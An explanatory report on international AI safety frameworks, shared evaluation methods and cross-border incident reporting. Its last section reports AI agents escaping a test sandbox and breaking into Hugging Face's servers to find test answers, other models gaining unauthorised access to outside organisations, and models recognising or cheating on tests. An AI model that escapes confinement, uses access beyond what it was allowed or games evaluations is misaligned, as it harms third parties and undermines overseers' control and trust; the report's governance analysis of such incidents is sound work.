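# International frameworks for AI safety and the role of forums such as Davos in setting them

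## What an international AI safety framework is

An international AI safety framework is a set of shared commitments, procedures and institutions that several states or companies accept to keep the most capable artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. It may be legally binding or voluntary. No single framework covers the world, but there are many partial ones. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) list, among others, the 2019 principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, a 2021 UNESCO recommendation on ethics, a 2023 G7 process and a 2024 Council of Europe treaty. They note that many such efforts consist of voluntary promises or very broad principles. The number of frameworks has grown since. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), a United Nations scientific panel found over 40 types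 of AI governance instrument in 2026 and judged AI governance to be largely voluntary and concentrated in companies.

### Frontier models and what can go wrong with them

Safety frameworks mostly concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising a contract and answering a chemistry question. Because the highest level of capability keeps rising, every framework needs a way to determine which models it currently covers.

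One way to decide which models to regulate is to count compute, the computing power used to train a model, in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Officials like this measure because compute depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain, and because more of it has tended to yield more capable models. The European Union's AI Act singles out models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and an executive order under President Biden used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulating at thresholds from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup>. This ten-thousandfold spread suggests that nobody has derived the right number.

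A training-compute threshold also becomes outdated, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute, and recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after the main training run and from extra computing when the model is used. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report led by two Beijing institutions and a Cambridge researcher, therefore defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed compute threshold, and includes the software agents and robots that developers build on top of the models. This definition fits its purpose better, but it depends on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold, and these are much less reliable than measurements of compute.

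The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by over 100 experts, sorts the dangers of AI into three kinds. One is misuse, in which a person uses a model to do deliberate harm. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons.

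Malfunctions cause harm that nobody intends. In ordinary cases, an AI system invents facts or writes broken code. The extreme case is loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities for this, but their evidence stops before December 2025, so the judgement is about models that are now a year old. They also reported that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, which makes any such judgement harder to check.

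Finally, wider social harm comes from millions of people using AI as intended. Examples include fewer entry-level jobs in some trades and a habit of trusting AI output without checking it. Bengio and colleagues call these "systemic risks", but the EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to refer to the high-impact capabilities of the models themselves. Scholefield and colleagues leave social harm out of their review because the treaty proposals they discuss do not directly apply to it. Most of what is called an AI safety framework is about misuse and malfunction.

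### From talk to treaty

Press reports tend to use "agreement" for four things that differ a great deal in how far they oblige anyone.

A forum is a place where parties meet and talk, such as the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos or the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. The Geneva session was the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN member states, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A forum may produce a framework, but attending one does not oblige parties to do anything afterwards.

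A declaration is a text in which governments state a shared view or intention. It is a form of soft law, which means written commitments that are not legally binding but carry political weight, so a government that ignores them may annoy its partners. The Pax Silica declaration, a United States initiative of December 2025 on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026 and legally binds none of them.

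A technical standard is an agreed, detailed specification of how to build, measure or document something. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives the example of standards for authenticating AI-generated content, so that systems in different countries can recognise each other's labels. A standard is optional on its own, but once a law, a contract or a big customer requires compliance, it can constrain a company far more than a declaration signed by heads of state. *Position* (2026), which calls for shared technical protocols alongside AI laws, argues that without common standards, one country may class a system as low risk while its neighbour classes it as high risk, and the developer pays for two assessments.

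Under international law, a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, meaning they formally confirm their consent. For most treaties, signing is a promise to consider ratifying.

A framework can combine all four, and it does not need a single law for everyone. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) looks for ways to make different regimes' rules and technology compatible. Interoperability here means that results accepted under one country's rules count under another's. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic failure modes, likewise holds that coordination does not require identical regulation, as long as someone attends to the gaps between regimes.

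### The Council of Europe's convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which its sponsors call the first legally binding treaty on AI, shows that a treaty can be binding in form yet fall far short of creating a working obligation. The Council of Europe, a human rights body of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It aims to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024).

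The treaty had 21 signatories after Albania signed in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). They include the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page shows one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026, and its latest entry of any kind dates from June. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. It takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. On that record, the treaty is not in force, and it could not take effect before April 2027 even if the four missing ratifications all arrived in December 2026.

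The convention leaves gaps in its coverage of frontier models. Governments must apply it to their own use of AI and to contractors acting for them. For other private companies, including those that build frontier models, each state declares whether it will apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU declared that it will apply the principles through its existing AI Act. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, connects the treaty's handling of public and private users to the setting in which states negotiated it. That setting may explain the compromise.

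The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption. That is slightly too strong, since the convention still expects such activities to respect international law, but the objection holds in practice because a government can call almost anything national security. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who considers the treaty's duties "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that enforcement is in doubt.

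The exemption that matters most for safety, though it has drawn less attention, is for research and development on systems not yet available for use. The convention does not cover this work unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. But a company first learns what its model can do in the months between training and release, and a loss of control could begin in the laboratory during that time. Most of the convention's duties begin after release. It is best read as a decent human rights treaty about the use of AI rather than as a safety regime for frontier models.

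### Why act internationally at all

If treaties are this slow and leave this many gaps, governments might reasonably prefer to pass their own laws. The argument that national laws are not enough has three premises: the harms cross borders, a state or company that is careful alone loses ground to competitors, and national rules cannot reach foreign developers. Scholefield and colleagues report similar reasons from the research literature, and one more: verification, or checking that another party is keeping its commitments, will probably need cooperation too, because the supply chain for AI hardware is global.

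Suppose a precaution, such as three more months of testing, costs a country *c* and prevents harm worth *b* to the world, of which a share *s* would have fallen on that country. Acting alone, the country takes the precaution only if *s* × *b* is greater than *c*, although the world gains whenever *b* is greater than *c*. If the harm is worth 100 and a quarter of it would fall at home, the country will spend up to 25 by itself, and precautions costing between 25 and 100 won't be taken even though they would prevent more harm than they cost. Competition makes this worse, because part of *c* is the advantage lost to rivals. That part shrinks or disappears if the rivals take the same precaution.

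**The harms cross borders.** This claim, that *s* is well below one, is hard to dispute for cyberattacks or pathogens. Companies sell access to models over the internet, and nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) attributes the growth of global initiatives partly to such spillovers. Lawsuits could in principle correct the problem by making developers compensate foreign victims, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) explains that they often would not, because it is unclear which country's law governs, standards of compensation differ, and some states have much weaker courts than others.

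The best reply is that national rules may still suffice, because so few nations host the developers. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the UN panel's figures in Tanner and colleagues, so two good national laws would cover about 90% of it. This is a strong argument that action need not wait for 193 states to sign. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) makes a different but compatible argument that coordination can start with domestic schemes and bilateral deals, and that even partial coordination helps willing participants predict each other's reactions. But the reply does not show that the United States and China would take other countries' losses into account when writing those laws. Both have the same *s* problem as everyone else, and other countries have no vote on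 either law.

**Competition makes it hard to be cautious alone.** *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, describes states and companies as caught in an arms race in which it is "impossible to unilaterally apply the brakes". Bengio and colleagues say, more cautiously, that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed before risk management. At the extreme, this leads to a race to the bottom in which each competitor drops precautions to keep up.

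"Impossible" is too strong, since companies have shown a fair amount of restraint on their own. Twelve published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, mostly without a legal requirement, and some accepted the cost of extra safeguards against biological misuse. By May 2026 five American developers had agreements that let a US government centre evaluate their models. Caution can also be profitable, because failures erode customers' trust. So the objection holds for cheap precautions such as testing, documentation and sharing information, where *c* is small and a company may act out of self-interest. It is much weaker for expensive ones. We can't tell from this record whether a company would shelve its best model for a year while a competitor sold an equivalent, which is the case where an agreement would be needed most.

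Rules set by one country or bloc can reach foreign AI developers if its market is large enough. The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, the date of Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026), and they cover companies that place models on the European market, wherever the head office is. Most countries don't have a market of that size. A small country that sets demanding rules by itself may have to go without the product. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) raised the possibility that developers would be unwilling to export to places whose rules they found unsuitable.

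Even a country with a large market has leverage only over companies that want to sell there. It has little over a foreign laboratory that keeps a model for internal use, or a criminal abroad who runs a downloaded copy. To pursue the criminal, police need help from police in other countries. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* finds that standard procedures for this are lacking, and suggests the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which provides for sharing evidence across borders, as a template. The premise therefore holds for small states generally, and for large states when the danger comes from AI that isn't sold in their markets.

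### Four questions for any framework

It is hard to judge a framework's force from its title, so it helps to ask of each framework whom it binds, what it commits them to, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

The Council of Europe's convention does poorly on most of them. It will bind the states that ratify it, and each state will decide how far to bind companies. States must "adopt or maintain measures" against risks to human rights and democracy, including testing before first use "where appropriate", and must assess whether some uses need a ban. The convention contains no capability threshold, meaning a measured level of ability at which a duty begins, so two governments could run very different regimes and both claim to comply. It requires each party to have an independent domestic oversight body and to submit a report, written by its own government, to a conference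 of the parties within two years of joining (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties that disagree about compliance settle the dispute through negotiation or another peaceful means they both accept. A party can withdraw on about three months' notice.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, invites developers to give the US government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The order is national and voluntary, and it expressly disclaims any compulsory licence. But its access provision is more concrete than anything in the convention, and it would let officials examine models before release, a stage the convention mostly leaves out. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order gives no evaluative purpose for this access beyond identifying which models the order covers.

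Checking compliance is a more general weakness. The World Internet Conference's report assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most did relatively well on having institutions and worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or escapes its intended control. Without such arrangements, a government would struggle to notice a breach on its own territory and would find it even harder to prove one in another country.

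## Common tests and safety standards

Governments that want to restrict dangerous models first have to agree on how to identify them. In a shared testing regime, several countries would measure the same hazard by the same method, impose a duty when a model gets a certain result, and accept each other's findings. As of December 2026, no such regime is complete, but parts of one exist. Government institutes have tested models together, companies file safety reports in a common format, and the European Union has made some testing compulsory.

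### From a hazard to a duty

Testers begin by naming a specific hazard. "Cyber risk" is too vague to test, but they can measure whether a model lets an untrained person break into a company's network. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which links government testing bodies from nine countries and the EU, published its first guide to good practice in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to write down a test's purpose and the exact ability it measures before they run it.

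Testers then choose a test. For hacking, a common choice is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a deliberately flawed computer system and find a line of text hidden there. A useful test is hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones, and its answers must not have leaked into the models' training data. It should also be relevant to the danger in question, which is harder to establish because a model that finds hidden flags may still fail against a real network with people defending it.

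Testers also have to decide how much effort to put into capability elicitation, which means adjusting instructions, tools and settings to bring out what a model can do. With too little elicitation, they may report that a model lacks an ability when it was only given a confusing instruction. Too much tuning on the same questions inflates the score. NAAIMES therefore recommends splitting the questions into a handful for first exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. Testers must also decide whether to switch off the model's safeguards. Tests with safeguards on show what an ordinary user could get from the model, while tests with them off show what a thief could get from a stolen copy.

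The next step is to set the capability threshold. Justifying a particular number requires a risk model, a theory of how the measured ability would lead to real harm. Network members and companies discussed this in San Diego in December 2025, but whether evaluations should use risk models at all remained an open question, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The 2026 guide does not cover the interpretation of results, so the shared method does not explain how to judge danger from a score.

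Once a model crosses the threshold, a duty applies, which might range from telling a government to withholding the model. The testers then publish enough for others to repeat the work, though a full account of a biological or cyber test could help an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's safety institute has proposed sharing aims and methods but holding back the dangerous datasets.

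The last step is mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's test results as its own. This requires a government to trust a foreign laboratory, and progress has been slow. Tech Policy Press' *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* describes certification schemes multiplying without mutual recognition agreements between them.

### How the protocol can decide the result

An agreement that sets a threshold for success at a dangerous task, but not the number of attempts allowed, would leave the outcome to whoever runs the test. Suppose a duty applies to any model that succeeds at least 50% of the time, and a certain model succeeds in 20% of single attempts. If testers allow one attempt, the model is well below the threshold. If they allow five independent attempts and count any success, the model fails only when all five attempts fail, so it succeeds 67% of the time (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>)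 and is well above the threshold. With three attempts the figure is 49%, and with four it is 59%.

The arithmetic assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. A model could also score 20% by always solving the same fifth of the tasks and never solving the rest, in which case extra attempts would change nothing. Real models fall somewhere in between. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two models ten attempts at each of 79 hacking tasks. One model solved 39 of the tasks (49%) in some attempts but not others, and the other model did so for 45 (57%).

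The five-attempt figure is the better guide for hazards where a criminal can try again unnoticed, because one success is enough. If a first failure would alert the defenders, the single-attempt figure is better. This is another reason to name the hazard before choosing the protocol.

*A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes how government institutes got different scores from the same model on the same test. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first measured 89.9% and the United States 96.4%. The teams compared code and traced the gap to a limit on answer length and to the way their software picked out the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

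Scores on a reading test varied more widely, and no bug explained the difference. Britain measured the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5, and the United States, which had put more effort into its instructions to the model, at 82.7. All three measurements were defensible. If a treaty had set a threshold of 80, the model would have crossed it only in the American test.

### What joint testing has found

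The Network has published three joint exercises, including that pilot. The second, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), tested how well safeguards work outside English. Institutes translated over 6,000 prompts, on subjects from privacy to violent crime, and put them to two open-weight models in ten languages. Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though within roughly 10–15% of the English results.

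The practical lessons are probably more useful than the scores, which came from a single run per language. Literal translation wasn't enough, because a prompt full of English names doesn't test how a model treats a Telugu speaker. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid blunt refusals, which would be impolite, so a grading program that looks for a flat "no" could easily misread their answers.

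The third exercise, in 2025, moved from chatbots to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led one on hacking. In the fraud and leaks strand, one model handled an average of about 46% of tasks acceptably and the other about 23%. Seah and colleagues also counted it as a failure when an agent refused a harmless request and, in some tasks, when it couldn't work the tools, so not every failure was harmful. Canada's team found that agents could seem safe in Farsi because they sometimes began a harmful task but weren't competent enough to finish it. The team expects them to become less safe in that language as they become more capable.

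Automated grading was a weak point. Of the two AI models used as judges, one disagreed with human graders in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. Both tended to be more lenient than people, and they did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The test environment for the hacking strand also had some faults. One task gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

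In the hacking tests, rewording the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect on success, and doubling the amount of text a model could process hardly helped. A common protocol may therefore not need to standardize every setting, though these results come from two models and may not hold for stronger ones.

These exercises also show how unequal shared testing can be. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who did what in all three and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but no document shows it running a model in any of them. No document shows Canada running one either, so national income can't be the whole explanation, and either country may have chosen its role. But a country that cannot rerun a test has to take the result on trust, which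 is a poor basis for mutual recognition. The paper recommends giving every participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of the work.

The United States is a member of the Network but does not appear among the participants in the second and third exercises. The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A year later, it took its present name and narrowed its mission when members agreed to concentrate on measurement, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. It has no power to approve or block a model, and none of its exercises was meant to determine whether a model was safe.

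### What companies have promised

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the best-known attempt to get companies to set thresholds. They promised to publish a safety framework, to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. The written commitments cover most of the steps from hazard to duty, but each company chose its own tests and thresholds, and nobody outside the companies had the authority to check them.

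Safety frameworks became normal practice, with a dozen companies publishing or updating one in 2025, but common thresholds did not follow. In the Paris declaration of November 2026 (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), nine governments and nine companies were still promising to establish a common evaluation framework, and they cited Seoul as groundwork.

The G7's Hiroshima Process concentrates on disclosure. It produced a voluntary code of conduct in 2023, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a system for companies to report how they carry out the code's 11 actions, according to OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The companies all answer the same structured questions, but their answers are hard to compare. OECD's *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management* found that in the first 20 reports, the companies' approaches to identifying and evaluating risk were as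 diverse as the risks that concerned them. The OECD lists the companies that report but does not certify them or endorse what they write.

CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* counts only 25 organisations that had published reports by 4 May 2026. On 28 May the OECD (2026) launched a second version with simpler forms, separate questions for organisations that build models and those that only use them, and new material on agents. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, the Paris transport operator and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google, which the OECD (2025) named among the first to report, are not on the published list, but they may still report because submissions are open all year.

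A school can learn something from filling in such a form, but for frontier safety, a report from one leading developer matters more than reports from fifty users. The new version mainly targets smaller firms. Political support also looks thin. Tanner and colleagues note that the G7 leaders' texts in June 2026 did not mention the Hiroshima Process.

### Europe's code and its first standards

The European Union has gone further than anyone else in requiring evaluation by law. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art methods. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply, but developers who don't sign it must still meet the Act's requirements.

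The code's safety chapter sets conditions for accepting a test. NAAIMES cites an appendix requiring that evaluations show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means the score must reflect the model and not a bug, it must be informative about use outside the test, and another team must be able to get the same result. Singapore's first mathematics score would have lacked internal validity. The code does not set a common threshold. Developers define their own levels of risk and explain to the Commission why they consider a level acceptable. This is close to the Seoul arrangement, with the large difference that a regulator can now challenge the explanation.

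Technical standards are meant to supply the detail later. A company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law, which gives standards writers considerable influence. The responsible committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, had its first standard approved by the summer of 2026, and participants in a policy dialogue summarised by Tanner and colleagues considered this a success. The committee has worked mainly on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, and the EU has postponed the duties for those uses by 16 months. Developers of frontier models will have to rely on the code for now.

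### Minimum viable interoperability

Since no single rulebook is expected, some governments want to make the existing ones compatible. Costa Rica put forward the most concrete plan, which it called "minimal viable interoperability", at the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026. It asked countries to make progress on shared terms, comparable risk classes, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and multilingual tests before the next session, in New York in May 2027. The transcript, United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, shows that Costa Rica also wanted to prepare for mutual recognition of tests, audits and certificates.

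Chatham House supports the plan because its parts are technical rather than overtly political, so countries could make progress even while the great powers disagree. Common test methods would let a developer in a poorer country show that it complies with several regimes without paying for a certificate in each. Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) adds that a rule's effect matters more than its form.

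A facilitator in Geneva compared matching up AI rules to building adapters for different electrical plugs. It is harder than that, because the rules don't share a meaning for terms such as "transparency" in the way that all plugs share the volt. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company that has to follow many countries' rules at once, told the session that transparency in one international standard means that a model can be explained, whereas under the EU's AI Act it means having evidence such as system logs. Infosys tried to get an AI model to match up the rules automatically, but the model could do so only at the top level.

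A Japanese government adviser was more hopeful, saying that Japan and Singapore have been comparing the Hiroshima framework with the one used by ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, and have found far more in common than in conflict. The two accounts are compatible because voluntary frameworks are general and so tend to agree, while the conflicts Ahmed described appear when a company has to produce a specific document for a particular regulator.

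On this evidence, some of the five parts are closer to ready than others. Shared terms and a common document format look achievable by May 2027, since the Hiroshima forms offer a starting point. The Network's second exercise did much of the groundwork for multilingual tests. Incident reports first need an agreed definition of an incident. Risk classes look hardest, and Chatham House's label "technical" seems optimistic for them. A system's class often determines what its developer must do, and legislators in places such as the EU and Colorado have already written different classes into law. Changing those classes would mean reopening political bargains.

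### Whether tests can keep up

AI capabilities may advance too fast for any test that governments can agree on. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN scientific panel's finding that the capacity of AI agents for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, it would have grown between 7-fold and 32-fold in the 20 months the Network took from its founding to publish its first guide. The guide does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps a human attacker. Members plan to give particular attention to agents next.

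Testing methods stay useful for longer than individual tests. The advice to withhold some test questions, report the number of attempts and check automated judges against human ones will still apply to next year's tests. Governments can also define the threshold as an ability and let experts replace the test when it becomes too easy for models.

They could also build in a safety margin. If updating a test takes six months and capability doubles every four to seven months, a model could become 1.8 to 2.8 times as capable before the new test is ready. The duty would then have to begin at about 35–55% of the level considered dangerous. This margin would also burden models that are not yet dangerous, and developers would fight it.

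An outdated test also errs in a predictable direction, by understating what a model can do. If a model broke into a system during an old test, it can still break into that system. A test in which the model did nothing alarming is doubtful, because a better-prepared tester might have got it to do so.

Even an up-to-date test is less reliable if the model recognises it as a test. Seah and colleagues saw agents remark that they were in a simulation, and NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Agreeing on the number of attempts will not fix this. For now, shared tests are much more useful for detecting danger than for declaring a model safe, and a regime that treated the absence of warning signs as sufficient grounds for release would be relying on them too heavily.

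### Common methods without common limits

The other objection is that agreement on measurement changes little if governments can ignore the result. Two countries could agree that a model succeeds at a dangerous task 67% of the time, and one could still allow its sale. The Hiroshima reports contain no agreed limits, the Network sets none, and neither the Seoul signatories nor the EU's code settled on common ones.

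Supporters reply that until testers agree on what "succeeds 50% of the time" means, a promise to stop at 50% is empty, because each side can choose a protocol that keeps its own models below that level. Shared methods also make it harder for a government to hide behind a convenient test. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) therefore propose a UN-backed framework that would combine common tests, disclosure thresholds (the points at which developers must reveal information) and templates for mutual recognition.

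Developers can also come to follow a common test method without a treaty if one large market writes it into law. A developer that must meet the EU's conditions for a valid test has a reason to use the same test elsewhere, and smaller countries could then rely on the result without paying for their own. This is probably the most realistic route to a shared standard. However, any one market's rules have limited reach, and this route gives Europe a large say in what everyone measures.

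The AI safety institutes' joint work has improved the science of testing, but their published exercises contain no evidence that a government has held back a model because of a joint result. Measurement does have to come first, because governments can't enforce a limit that nobody can measure. But better measurement will lead to limits only if governments attach duties to the scores, and so far they have mostly let developers decide how to act on them.

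## Reporting incidents across borders

Governments test models to find dangers before anyone gets hurt. When a test misses a danger or goes wrong, governments rely on someone to report it.

AI incidents include serious harm, near misses, and escapes from intended control. A near miss is an event in which luck or a late intervention prevented harm. A software vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit, and it can remain in a program for years without causing an incident. A worrying test result is evidence of what a model can do within the test. If the model escapes the test, that is an incident, even if nobody has been harmed yet.

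Under definitions the OECD published in May 2024, an AI incident must involve actual harm, for example to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". In 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident. The framework helps officials compare cases from different countries, but it doesn't require anyone to report them. The European Commission wants its own reporting rules to align with the framework.

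### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, its flagship GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that staff had turned off the safeguards that block risky cyber activity and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents got out and entered Hugging Face's systems to find the test answers, apparently without human instruction. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

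OpenAI saw the first sign in late May, when an internal team noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. The first public notice came from the victim, about seven weeks after the first sign.

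If escaping control is enough to count as an incident, this one began in late May. Under the OECD's definitions, it was only a hazard until July. A reporting duty using the OECD's definition of an incident would have started after the break-in, too late for a warning to prevent it.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned article and so a weak source, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found six problematic runs from three incidents. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and the company had either not noticed or not disclosed this for up to three months.

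### What should trigger a report

In July 2025 only the European Union and China required incident reports for general-purpose AI, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found. California followed that September. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four categories:

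- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's trained parameters without permission, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

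The first three require actual harm on a scale that the Hugging Face breach did not reach. That leaves deception, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach meets every part of the definition. The agents bypassed restrictions, but public accounts in July did not show whether the agents tried to hide it. The test was designed to elicit hacking, which probably satisfies the condition about tests. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest part to meet, because the breach caused limited financial loss and no injuries. New York and Illinois define the term identically, so their laws have the same gap. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, considers the omission a mistake. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after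 its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The fourth category is also circular. A company has to establish that a model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has risen before it must give the state the information that would help determine whether either is true. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report when an event is unexpected, shows advanced ability in a field such as biology or hacking, or reveals a failure of safety or security.

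A wider trigger could bury officials in reports, depending on what it covers. Models routinely try to cheat on difficult tests, so a duty to report every attempt would be useless. Escapes are much rarer. Anthropic's review found one problematic run in about 23,500. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which would be an alarming safety record, but officials could handle that many reports. A duty to report whenever a model leaves its test environment would have covered the May escape without requiring anyone to interpret the model's motives.

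### Europe's duty and the research exemption

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. This is a lower bar than California's, but DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms are vague or undefined. It is unclear, for instance, whether copying private code counts as serious harm to property.

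OpenAI's conduct in two other cases shows how hard it is to predict what will prompt a report. The company filed one after its agents took over a German wiki, although nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. It did not report a security incident known as RubyGems, according to a Commission spokesperson cited in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

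The bigger dispute is whether the Act covers laboratory tests at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty, because the test was internal, the affected model was unreleased and Article 55 applies to models on the market. He calls the gap structural, since developers run their most demanding tests before release. The Council of Europe's convention has a very similar gap.

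*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol supports that reading, because a duty that applies to a marketed model could plausibly still apply while the model is being tested. This argument would not cover an incident involving only unreleased models. Another possible argument is that the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it's unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained. OpenAI never planned a real-world test, but its agents were on another company's servers. The exemption sensibly aims to spare researchers from regulation while their work affects nobody else. Applying it to a break-in at another company would not serve that purpose, though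 a court might still find that the text requires it.

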